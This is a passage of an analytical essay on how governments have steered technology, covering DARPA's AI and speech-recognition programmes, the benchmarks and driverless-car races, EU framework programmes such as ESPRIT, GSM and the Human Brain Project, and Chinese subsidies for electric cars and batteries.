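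In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small neural network on about 1,200 simulated road images. It learned to steer from images without hand-written rules for finding the road. A later system, which combined this approach with a hand-designed model of the road, steered a NavLab vehicle for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States in 1995. DARPA's plan had relied on expert systems, so this success came from outside its chosen path, but the agency had paid for the vehicle on which Pomerleau tested his network.

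### What lasted

Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, compared most of the agency's managers to swimmers who pick a destination and struggle towards it against the current. He preferred to be a surfer, waiting for a technology that was already moving. He thought expert systems were not moving, because faster computers did not improve them much. The bottleneck was writing and organising the rules, and adding rules made the systems harder to understand and control. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz moved money to parallel computers and started a small programme on neural networks.

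MITI, meanwhile, kept to its original plan. But DARPA's freedom to change course had drawbacks too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told Roland and Shiman that Schwartz had dismissed three years of their work after a half-hour briefing. The next director, Barry Boehm, restored the AI funding.

Parallel computing became the programme's most visible success. DARPA backed several designs, including the Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines from up to 65,536 simple processors, and a series of machines from Intel. Both companies set world speed records in 1991. *Computer technology* (Alic 2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. As with France's CII, these sales showed little about what other buyers wanted, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy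 in 1994. Congress's auditors had complained in 1993 that DARPA neglected software and had made no major purchases of new machines from rivals of the two companies it favoured.

Computing eventually took the parallel path. Today's supercomputers and the data centres that train neural networks use thousands of processors. *ARPA and SCI* counts this as a big success for the programme, even though current machines look nothing like the Connection Machine. But other companies also had a strong reason to adopt parallel computing, because engineers were approaching the physical limits of what one fast processor could do. The graphics cards that made large neural networks practical came from the market for video games. DARPA probably made parallel computing arrive sooner, but it is hard to show that it did more.

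The programme also supported MOSIS, a shared service that made chips for researchers. An engineer could email a design and receive working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. In its busiest year, 1989, MOSIS handled 1,880 projects. The service made every new design cheaper to try without DARPA having to decide which was best.

Expert systems proved useful for narrower jobs. One planning program, DART, helped organise American transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that this alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI* attributes a bolder claim to DARPA's director at the time, that DART repaid 30 years of the agency's AI spending within months.

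Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed". Alic criticises them for not comparing its spending with what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after it. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much difference the extra billion dollars made.

### How shared tests changed speech recognition

DARPA largely stopped funding speech recognition in the mid-1970s. Critics thought that researchers in the field were attached to elegant theories and could not show whether their systems were improving. When the agency returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, one of its managers, Charles Wayne, addressed this criticism by asking the US standards institute, now called NIST, to prepare recordings that every team would use. He judged the programme by the teams' scores.

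One of the first collections, TIMIT, had 630 people reading ten sentences each, about five hours of speech in all. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, points out that TIMIT already had the separate training and test sections that are now standard. An evaluation worked roughly like this:

1. The organisers record many speakers and write down exactly what each one says.
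2. Every team receives some of the recordings, with the transcripts, to build its system.
3. Each team runs its finished system on recordings it has not used before.
4. NIST scores all the results by the same rule, and the teams meet to compare scores and explain their methods.

The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the speaker said, S is the number the system replaced with a wrong word, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. If someone says "the ship left port at noon" and the system writes "the ships left at noon", it has replaced one word and left out another, an error rate of two in six, or 33 per cent.

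Two technical paths competed on these tests. On one, specialists wrote down what they knew about speech, such as which sound frequencies mark a "t" and how people pronounce it in the middle of a word. On the other, the computer estimated probabilities from recordings and text. Given a sound A, a statistical system looks for the words W that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that someone would say those words. "Two ships" and "too ships" sound the same, so the first term cannot distinguish them, but the second term is much higher for "two ships". Most teams calculated the first term with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities.

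The statistical systems won. By late 1989 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx recognised about 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. Other teams could see the scores, hear how the winners' systems worked and copy their methods. The organisers then set harder tasks. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on news broadcasts fell from 16.2 to 13.5 per cent in one year.

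Wayne only had to choose a task and a score, so no official had to decide that statistics were better than hand-written knowledge. Researchers changed their methods because otherwise they would have kept losing in front of their colleagues and sponsor. This approach avoids much of the difficulty that MITI faced in 1982, when it had to choose a path before anyone could compare results.

DARPA didn't invent the statistical approach. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, credit the agency with first developing probabilistic modelling for speech, but Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had worked on it since the 1970s, and so had mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, another defence research body. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names both Jelinek and Wayne as central to the spread of shared tests. IBM would probably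 have continued without DARPA, but the tests made it much easier for everyone else to see that IBM's approach worked.

The measure also favoured the statistical path. Statistical systems need hours of transcribed speech to learn from, while a linguist writing rules gains much less from them. The word error rate also doesn't measure whether a system can explain its answer. Explanation had been one of the attractions of expert systems, but DARPA did not make it the goal of a major programme until its explainable AI programme began in 2017. A government that sets a common test will tend to get the properties the test measures and may lose others.

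The method spread well beyond speech. The image-recognition contest that a neural network won in 2012 also used shared photographs for training, unseen ones for testing and a single error rate for scoring.

### The driverless-car races

In 2004 DARPA tried a different kind of common test, offering $1 million to whoever built the vehicle that drove itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005, on a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes.

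Stanley relied heavily on machine learning. Its lasers could measure only nearby ground, so the software learned how the smooth patches they found appeared on camera, then used that to identify drivable ground further ahead. Carnegie Mellon's team put more effort into planning the route beforehand, and had people check it against maps and aerial images. Its two vehicles came second and third, the faster only 11 minutes behind Stanley.

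The race showed that vehicles could drive themselves across a desert, but it was a weak test of which method was best. An 11-minute gap after seven hours could easily have come from a mechanical fault or a cautious choice of speed. The speech evaluations compared systems on many sentences and repeated the comparison every year, so luck mattered less.

The race had a clearer effect on where people and money went. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, was in the crowd and later persuaded Stanley's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, to start the company's driverless-car project, now called Waymo. Thrun recruited several other veterans of the races. *ARPA and SCI* argues that Waymo would not exist without the races, and that the races descended directly from the vehicles of the 1980s. The military gained less. Congress had set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate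 without crews by 2015, and the military fell far short of it.

### Who paid for neural networks?

DARPA's early money helped make symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules, the dominant approach. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) describes how researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon could work for 10 to 15 years with almost no pressure to produce applications. One MIT project, for instance, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Symbolic AI was the first to receive the kind of patient, undirected grants that later admirers of neural networks often argue for, though its grants were larger than the ones they propose.

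Neural networks depended more on other sponsors. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Interest fell after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little the simplest networks could compute. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, for their support.

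DARPA then reconsidered neural networks. It ran a study of them from October 1987 to February 1988, directed by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and followed it with a programme reportedly worth about $33 million over a little more than two years. But many researchers stopped working on neural networks during the 1990s, when other statistical methods often performed as well with less computing power.

Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), partly because he disliked American military funding. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led and which brought together researchers including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid mainly for meetings and collaboration. By 2012, when Hinton's team won the image-recognition contest, the programme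 had spent a few million dollars, less than 1 per cent of the cost of Strategic Computing.

CIFAR was one of several groups that kept neural network research going. The researchers it funded give it much of the credit, and it gave them a community when other scientists were rejecting their papers. But at Bell Labs, a private laboratory, LeCun had developed neural networks that read cheques, and a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber won a 2011 traffic-sign recognition contest with neural networks trained on graphics cards. Without CIFAR's funding, neural networks would probably still have taken over, perhaps a few years later and with fewer of their leaders in Canada.

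The shared tests mattered too. In 2009 Hinton's students tried a deep neural network, one with many layers, on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings, and it made fewer errors than earlier methods. DARPA had paid for the recordings more than twenty years before, in a programme that favoured a different approach. Because the test was public and speech researchers were familiar with its scores, the students could show them that the new method was better without first persuading them of the theory.

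The best argument for small grants is therefore that they are cheap. When a path needs something its sponsor cannot supply, as neural networks did during Japan's Real World Computing programme, a large budget will achieve little more than a small one. A government could support twenty neglected paths at $500,000 a year each for $10 million a year, about a tenth of Strategic Computing's annual cost. Most would fail and be forgotten, which is one reason the single success of CIFAR's programme makes patient funding look more reliable than it is.

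### Does DARPA deserve its reputation?

The same problem affects DARPA's reputation as a whole. People remember the ARPANET, but Roland and Shiman write that the agency may fail in 85 per cent of its attempts and that its directors never mention Strategic Computing when they list its achievements to Congress. DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support. The official responsible thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Outsiders rarely see the agency's internal records, so they mostly judge it by the projects it publicises.

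A funder that takes risks will often fail. Azoulay and colleagues (2018), quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, argue that DARPA's method suits research with a practical mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where promising ideas are not reaching users by themselves. They describe a technology's progress as an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. DARPA's method suits the start of the curve, where a manager's judgement and a few million dollars may be enough to start the rapid improvement.

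Speech recognition in 1986 seems to fit this description, but expert systems seemed to fit it in 1983 too. They had produced several impressive demonstrations and were short of computing power, so it was reasonable to think the steep part of the curve lay ahead. In fact, the demonstrations were close to the limit of what hand-written rules could do. Azoulay and colleagues offer a sensible guide to the kind of problem DARPA should take on, but a manager still has to guess where on the curve a technology lies.

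The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from ARPA-E, an agency that the US Department of Energy runs on DARPA's model. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 clean-technology start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with applicants it had rejected, start-ups funded by a related government programme, and other similar clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E firms patented more than any of the three comparison groups. Measured by survival, venture capital, and sale or stock-market listing, they also did better than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-technology start-ups.

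The advantage over rejected applicants could mean that ARPA-E's money helped, or only that its managers recognised good firms. With 25 firms, the study could also have missed a moderate commercial benefit. Still, the pattern resembles the one Branstetter and Sakakibara found in Japan, where the clear gain was also in patents.

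## What did Europe's framework programmes change?

The framework programmes are the multi-year budgets through which the European Union, and the European Community before it, funds research. The first began in 1984 with 3.75 billion ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. The eighth, Horizon 2020, had €75.6 billion for 2014 to 2020, and the ninth, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. Most of the money goes to consortia, in which companies, universities and research institutes from several countries work on a project together. The programmes built lasting research networks but mostly spread their money over many technical paths. Evaluators have struggled to show that the programmes made European industry more competitive.

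### Why the money is spread so widely

An earlier European research programme stalled because governments could not agree on which technology to pursue. Six countries founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. *40 years of Framework Programmes in 70 years of EU research* (Kastrinos, 2024) describes how they then disagreed about which type of reactor to build. France had chosen natural-uranium reactors to protect its military and energy independence, and wanted Euratom to choose them too. The other members preferred enriched uranium, with American technology and fuel. In 1967 ministers failed to agree on a five-year plan for Euratom's research centre, which then had to run on provisional monthly budgets. Its staff went on strike, some of them on hunger strike.

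The framework programmes make such a deadlock less likely, because governments do not have to agree on a single design. National governments and the European Parliament settle the budget and the broad themes, such as health or transport. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults companies and researchers, negotiates the details with national officials and publishes calls for proposals. A call sets an objective, for example a safe way to pay online, and consortia propose ways of meeting it. Independent experts score the proposals, and the Commission funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out.

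According to the European Commission's *Ex post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024), the programme issued more than 1,000 calls and attracted over 285,000 eligible proposals. It funded 35,426 projects, about 12 per cent of eligible proposals. Nearly 15,000 of the projects were collaborative, with an average of 11 participants each.

Governments can press for themes in which their own researchers are strong, and consultation gives established companies and laboratories a say in what the calls cover. *Understanding the Long Term Impact of the Framework Programme* (Arnold, Mahieu and colleagues, 2011) found that the main themes changed little between 1994 and 2006. Information technology, for instance, received between €3.6 billion and €3.8 billion in each of the three programmes of that period. The study suggests that this stability comes from the search for consensus. The stability keeps research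 communities going but leaves very little money for radical changes. In one survey the study cites, applicants said the projects that the Commission accepted were less risky than the ones it rejected.

The EU would also find it hard to steer a field against the wishes of its member states. Horizon 2020 made up only 10 per cent of public research spending in the EU, and national and regional governments controlled most of the rest.

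### ESPRIT and the European computer industry

The first framework programme included ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology. *The IT Revolution and Europe* (Santangelo, 1997) describes the gap its founders wanted to close. IBM held half of the European computer market, and Europe's 1975 trade surplus in information technology became a deficit within a decade. Each of the larger countries had supported its own computer maker, and these firms often looked for partners in the United States rather than in neighbouring countries.

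Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, invited the heads of twelve large companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and Bull, to meetings where they worked out ESPRIT's main aims. Japan's Fifth Generation project added to the urgency, but Kastrinos traces ESPRIT's design to the earlier VLSI project. The Community paid half the cost, and the participants paid the rest.

The twelve companies took part in about two-thirds of ESPRIT's first 180 projects. Arnold and colleagues write that much of the early effort went into propping up mainframe makers such as Britain's ICL and France's Bull. IBM dominated the world mainframe market, and smaller computers were about to take much of it. Mainframe makers are unlikely to design a programme around the decline of their own product, so Davignon's meetings probably tied ESPRIT to a technology that was already losing ground. ESPRIT's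 later phases moved towards software and applications.

ESPRIT changed how European companies worked together. Olivetti had mostly looked for partners in the United States, but after joining several ESPRIT projects it formed close links with Bull and Siemens. Small firms and universities joined large companies in many projects, some of which worked on common technical standards, such as a shared design for factory computer systems. Arnold and colleagues also credit framework funding with strengthening computing research in Ireland and Greece.

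It is much harder to tell whether any of this made European firms more competitive. Santangelo points out that the twelve companies made 71 agreements with one another and the same number with American firms. But the count covers 1980 to 1985, and ESPRIT began only in 1984, so most of these agreements probably had other causes.

Official evaluations of the framework programmes had similar problems. The Commission usually ordered them during a programme or soon after it ended, to help plan the next one. Few projects could have led to products by then, so evaluators relied on asking participants, and companies that hoped for another grant had a reason to answer favourably. In a survey covering 1990 to 1998, 60 per cent of companies said they had become more competitive, but only 26 per cent said the project had increased their turnover.

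Comparing participants with other organisations did not isolate the programmes' effect, because strong organisations were more likely to win grants. At five Swedish universities, researchers in EU projects were cited more than their colleagues, but this was already true before they joined. There were also few similar laboratories left for comparison, because so many of Europe's leading ones took part.

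In the 1990s, some evaluators tried to estimate the benefits in money. One study of an industrial technology programme claimed that each euro of public money had produced €6.60 of "economic gain". Arnold and colleagues criticise the method behind such estimates because it can count the same benefit more than once. If a new product earns €10 million and draws on two projects, the evaluation of each project may count the full €10 million. The method also measures what participants gained, while the usual reason for subsidising research is that others benefit too.

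Arnold and colleagues found clearer effects when they looked at particular fields over a longer period. The programmes helped European researchers in quantum computing to organise while the field was still new, and to become fully competitive with other leading regions. In solar power, they funded three successive generations of cell technology. Both cases look more like help for a whole field than a choice of one path within it. They are favourable examples, because the researchers chose areas where a long-term effect seemed likely.

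### Did the firms become more productive?

Aguiar and Gagnepain (2017), in *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They compared firms in the information technology part of the Fifth Framework Programme with other firms drawn at random from a database of large European companies. This part of the programme, which ran from 1998 to 2002, was closer to the market than most framework research. Their sample had 379 participating firms, each in a single project, across 315 projects. The average project had about nine participants, lasted 27 months and cost €3 million, of which the EU paid a little over half.

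Participants were much larger than the other firms and differed in ways the data did not record, such as the quality of their managers. Aguiar and Gagnepain therefore looked for something that made firms more likely to join but had no other effect on their performance. They chose the amount of programme money available in each firm's industry, and argued that the EU had set its priorities by social needs rather than by which industries were doing well. The analysis had three steps:

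1. Using data from 1997 to 1999, they estimated how a firm's chance of joining depended on the money available in its industry, its size, its market share and other characteristics.
2. They used this relationship to predict each firm's chance of joining between 2000 and 2006.
3. They used the predictions to isolate differences in participation that did not come from unrecorded qualities of the firms, and measured how productivity varied with those differences.

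They report that participation raised labour productivity, or value added per employee, by at least 44.4 per cent but had no significant effect on profit margins. The productivity figure is surprisingly high, and the coefficients in their main results, 0.440 and 0.505 on a logarithmic scale, imply even larger gains of 55 and 66 per cent. The average EU grant works out at less than €190,000 per participant, which is very little for a large company.

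Part of the explanation is that the estimate applies only to firms that joined because more money was available. It covers a small software firm that could not have afforded the project without a grant, but not a large electronics company that would have joined anyway. When Aguiar and Gagnepain left out the less productive participants, the effect shrank. They found no significant average effect when they compared changes over time for all participants with changes for other firms.

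The measure of available money is also questionable. The study had no data on how much the EU had set aside for each industry, so it added up the grants won by projects that included firms from that industry. An industry with many promising applicants would therefore appear to have more money available. The study found no systematic link between an industry's earlier productivity and its funding, but the money could still have gone to industries that were about to grow.

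The results suggest that a grant can help some firms a great deal, but they are weak evidence that the programme raised productivity across European industry. Aguiar and Gagnepain also cite earlier work by Benfratello and Sembenelli, who found no significant improvement among firms in the third and fourth framework programmes but did find improvement among firms in Eureka. Eureka is a separate scheme, launched by European governments in 1985, in which companies propose their own projects, usually closer to commercial use.

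### Two standards: HD-MAC and GSM

Eureka chose a bad path in at least one case, despite being close to the market. One of its largest projects developed HD-MAC, a European standard for high-definition television. Japan had proposed its own system as a world standard in 1986. European governments and manufacturers, led by Philips and Thomson, wanted to keep Japanese companies from taking over the market for television sets. The Community supported them by requiring satellite broadcasters to use the MAC family of standards, which was supposed to move viewers gradually to HD-MAC.

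The rule covered only high-powered broadcasting satellites. In 1989 Sky began broadcasting to Britain from Astra, a satellite outside the rule, in a format that worked with existing television sets, so viewers had little reason to buy expensive new ones. HD-MAC was also analogue, and in 1990 the American company General Instrument showed that digital compression could fit high-definition television into an ordinary channel. The EU gave up on HD-MAC in 1993.

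Few engineers in 1986 expected digital high-definition broadcasting so soon, which makes the original choice easier to defend than the decision to continue after 1990. European broadcasters and manufacturers then developed DVB, a family of digital standards that many countries outside Europe adopted.

GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, was far more successful. In the early 1980s European countries had incompatible mobile networks, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in the next. Europe's telephone administrations set up a working group in 1982 to design a common system. The group tested rival designs in Paris in 1986 and chose a narrowband digital system in 1987, although France and Germany had favoured a different approach. That same year, the Community told its members to reserve radio frequencies for the new system, and operators from 13 countries promised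 to open networks. The first commercial service began in Finland in 1991, and by 2004 GSM had more than a billion users worldwide.

The GSM standard benefited from increasing returns. Each new network gave travellers another country where their phones worked, and let manufacturers spread their costs over more customers. The operators' promise reduced the risk that everyone would wait for someone else to adopt the standard first. Manufacturers backed HD-MAC, but the broadcasters who would have to use it made no similar commitment. The GSM group had also compared working systems before choosing, much as DARPA did with speech recognition. Mobile phones would certainly have spread without European governments, but probably with more competing standards, as happened in the United States.

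Neither standard was mainly a framework project. Arnold and colleagues describe the Commission as one of several contributors to GSM. Framework research influenced the next generation of mobile phones more directly, because a project called FRAMES helped develop the radio technology for the UMTS standard. Research projects can supply designs and bring future partners together, but a standard also needs network operators or broadcasters to adopt it.

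### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the EU did put a large research budget behind one vision. It chose two "flagships", ten-year projects that it expected to receive about €1 billion each. One studied graphene, a very thin form of carbon. The other was the Human Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said it would simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade.

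Markram planned to collect data on cells and their connections and build the simulation from the bottom up. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature because too little was known about how the parts worked together. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, who doubted it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". A contest for a very large grant rewards bold promises, which the judges cannot test until years after spending the money.

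In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive functions such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter to the Commission that complained of poor management and a loss of scientific direction, and asked it to reconsider the project before the next round of funding. An independent committee recommended setting clearer goals and restoring the cognitive research. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person executive with a larger group.

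The project then moved towards building shared tools. By its end, it had combined many of these in EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and computing services. It had also mapped around 200 brain regions and begun a trial in 11 French hospitals to test whether computer models of patients' brains could improve surgery for epilepsy. It had not simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, one of its members, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like".

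The final assessment was much more favourable. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024), written by an independent panel reporting to the Commission, concluded that the project had transformed several fields of brain research and technology. It describes the project's specific objective as building a digital infrastructure with which neuroscientists could collect, share and model data. This was among the original aims, and the project largely achieved it. The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. The targets did not measure progress towards simulating the brain, the promise by Markram that had made the project famous, so the project could exceed them without fulfilling it.

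The accounts also differ on how much the EU paid. Both give a total cost of €607 million, but the assessment attributes all of it to the EU, while Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million.

The EU changed course less than two years after the project began, whereas MITI kept to its plan for a logic machine for a decade. The protest helped because it came from scientists who understood the research and could refuse to take part. But the change saved the project's budget more than its original path, and nobody can say what European neuroscientists would have done with the same money in smaller grants. It is also unclear whether the project led other countries into large-scale brain research. The United States and Japan started their own programmes at about the same time, with different aims, although Pipa and colleagues write that the EU was first and others followed. The American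 programme concentrated on tools for observing and measuring the brain.

EBRAINS has outlived the project. In March 2023 the Commission turned down a request for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the competition. *Independent expert report*, an announcement by the organisation that runs EBRAINS, says a follow-on project will support the service from 2024 to 2026.

### Was Horizon 2020 worth the money?

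The Commission also judged Horizon 2020 as a whole positively. It estimated that each euro of cost would yield about five euros of benefit by 2040, and that the programme would add €429 billion to the EU's output between 2014 and 2040. Publications from its projects were cited twice as often as the world average. Companies that won grants increased their employment and turnover faster than companies whose applications failed.

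The winners, like the start-ups that ARPA-E funded, might have grown faster anyway, because the panels were trying to pick the best proposals. The five-euro estimate comes from models of the whole economy, and the European Commission acknowledges that these models give different answers for how long the benefits last. It also reports that the programme missed some of its targets and that the EU still trailed its main competitors in turning research into products. Applying took more effort than it did for other funding programmes, and most of that effort was wasted because so few proposals succeeded.

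*EU Innovation Policy* (2024), by Fuest, Gros, Tirole and colleagues, was harsher. It argued that Europe was stuck in a "middle technology trap", because European companies concentrated their research on established industries such as cars while American companies had moved into software and other fast-growing fields. It also said that too little EU money went to breakthrough research, and that Commission officials had too much influence over the European Innovation Council, which is supposed to fund such research. It recommended that the EU copy DARPA by giving expert programme managers more freedom to choose and stop projects, as Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, had already done in part.

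Both assessments can be right, because they make different comparisons. The Commission asked whether Europe was better off with Horizon 2020 than without it. Fuest and colleagues asked whether the same money could have achieved more under different rules. A programme that funds thousands of sound projects may easily repay its cost without moving industry into new fields. Fuest and colleagues' criticism fits what Arnold and colleagues found in 2011 about the effects of consensus. But managers with more freedom would also make larger mistakes, and the Human Brain Project shows how a single ambitious vision can go wrong.

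The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers 15,148 projects, with data up to January 2025. Most of the outside studies it draws on used programme data from mid-2023, barely two years after Horizon Europe started. The evaluation estimates effects on output and jobs with three economic models, but notes that the results depend on assumptions and do not measure the programme's actual impact. It has the same timing problem that Arnold and colleagues identified, because few of the projects had run long enough to change what European companies make.

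## Do China's plans choose technical paths or only sectors?

China's national plans mostly choose sectors, such as shipbuilding or electric cars. The choice between technical paths usually comes later, when ministries write the rules that decide which products qualify for a subsidy or a licence. Such rules led Chinese carmakers to switch battery types in the late 2010s, and the carmakers gradually switched back once the subsidies shrank. The government openly chose a path for mobile phones, and the country's largest operator spent about 200 billion yuan on a standard that hardly any other country used.

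### How a plan reaches a firm

Shipbuilding followed a typical sequence, which Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) describe in *Industrial Policy Implementation*:

1. The central government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010. It set output targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. (Deadweight is the load a ship can carry.)
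2. Government-directed banks lent cheaply to shipyards and their customers, and tax rules let the yards write off equipment faster.
3. Twelve provinces gave shipbuilding priority in their own plans, and sixteen did so in the next five-year period. New yards got land below the market price, and Jiangsu province set up special banks to finance them.

The shipyards met both targets several years early. Because the targets were set in tons, the yards could decide what kind of ship to build, so China chose a sector here but not a technical path.

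Ministries wrote more detailed rules for electric cars. Four of them jointly set the subsidies and the range and battery performance a model needed to qualify. The industry ministry keeps a catalogue of approved manufacturers, and a company not listed in it cannot legally make cars. Cities and provinces added their own subsidies and, until 2017, decided their size.

Local governments compete to have their own producers. According to S&P Global, more than 200 companies had permission to make electric vehicles by the end of 2018, and another 200 were waiting. This rivalry could widen the search for a good path if provinces backed different designs. But when national subsidies reward the same design everywhere, provinces have more reason to duplicate one another's factories. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) lists "destructive competition"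 among local governments as one of China's economic problems, along with weak demand and resistance from trading partners.

### How often does Beijing leave the method open?

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues that China's leaders direct local officials without dictating every step. Ang and her colleagues tried to measure this in *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang et al., 2026). They collected 337,038 central laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to 2023 and split them into 3.3 million paragraphs. Three trained researchers labelled about 6,000 paragraphs, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest. About 1.17 million paragraphs contained instructions for officials.

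| Type of instruction | Message to officials | Share of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | You can do this | 35.0% |
| Pressuring | You must do this | 23.4% |
| Flexible | Do this, but adapt the method | 19.1% |
| Ambiguous | You may or may not do this | 12.1% |
| Prohibiting | You cannot do this | 10.5% |

Flexible and ambiguous instructions together made up 31 per cent. Flexible instructions were especially common in science and technology, where the central government often asks for pilot schemes and local experiments.

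In *Industrial Policy Under Uncertainty* (2026), Ang gives online shopping as an example. In 2000 the central government described internet services only as providing information and designing web pages for a fee. Planners did not foresee e-commerce, but they left room for it. In 2015, after the industry had grown, they approved a request from Zhejiang province for special zones to expand e-commerce across borders.

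The figures are weaker evidence about technical paths than they may seem. A directive that ordered every city to promote battery cars but let each design its own pilot scheme would count as flexible, even though the central government had already picked the technology. The researchers also coded how clear an instruction's intent was, not how much detail it contained. One has to read the rules for a particular technology to find out whether the government left the path open.

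### Plug-in cars instead of ordinary hybrids

In 2001 China's science ministry began a research programme on three kinds of cleaner car: hybrids, battery cars and fuel-cell cars, which make electricity on board from hydrogen. The programme also funded parts that all three needed, such as motors. Like MITI's Real World Computing programme, it supported several technical paths at once.

Later subsidies were narrower. They began in pilot cities in 2009 and reached private buyers in 2010. The government came to reserve the label "new energy vehicle" for battery cars, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell cars. As TechNode's *China's changing strategy on NEVs* (2019) explains, it classed ordinary hybrids, which drivers cannot plug in, with petrol cars. Toyota and other Japanese companies led the world in ordinary hybrids, so Chinese makers had a better chance of catching up in cars that plug in.

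China's production of new energy vehicles grew from a few thousand in 2009 to about 330,000 in 2015, according to *Adjustment to subsidies for new energy vehicles in China* (2017), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The central government had spent 33.4 billion yuan by then. Some of it went to manufacturers that fraudulently bribed registration offices to license vehicles they had never built.

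China's car industry did take the plug-in path. Plug-in vehicles rose from 6.3 per cent of Chinese car sales in 2020 to 47.9 per cent in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Electric vehicle industry in China*. The national purchase subsidy had ended by 2023, although buyers still had a tax exemption.

Subsidies alone cannot explain why battery cars spread while fuel-cell cars remained rare. In 2017 the central government's subsidy for a fuel-cell car could reach 200,000 yuan, more than four times the maximum for a battery car. But battery cars had an advantage because batteries were becoming much cheaper.

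But subsidies helped make batteries cheaper by increasing car sales, and with them battery production. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated a learning rate of 9.2 per cent, meaning that a maker's costs fall by that much each time its accumulated output doubles. Three doublings would cut costs by about a quarter. This is the kind of increasing return that Arthur described.

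China also required subsidised cars to use domestic batteries. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summary of the battery study, reports that this rule helped the Chinese companies BYD and CATL gain experience and cut costs faster than Panasonic and Samsung. The rule left consumers and foreign suppliers worse off. Barwick and colleagues calculate that it would have harmed China overall if the government had introduced it five years later. This supports Arthur's advice to intervene early, though officials here happened to back a technology that was about to improve quickly.

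### Nickel batteries and iron batteries

Electric-car makers could choose between two main types of lithium battery. Iron-phosphate batteries are cheaper and less likely to catch fire. Nickel-based batteries, also called ternary batteries, store more energy per kilogram, so a car can go further on a battery of the same weight. Before 2017, BYD's best-selling models all used iron phosphate.

The subsidy rules never named a type of battery. But from January 2017, a battery car's pack had to store at least 90 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) for the car to qualify, and the subsidy was about 10 per cent higher if the pack stored over 120. *The new energy vehicle subsidy policy is coming to an end*, an article on the Chinese car-industry site 42how, says that most iron-phosphate packs then stored 70 to 80 Wh/kg, and that their makers could reach 90 with some improvement but would find 120 very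 difficult.

The government then made density matter much more. ICCT's *China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019) gives the figure by which the government multiplied a car's basic subsidy:

| Energy density of the pack (Wh/kg) | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 to 120 | 0.6 | No subsidy |
| 120 to 125 | 1.0 | No subsidy |
| 125 to 140 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 140 to 160 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
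| 160 or more | 1.2 | 1.0 |

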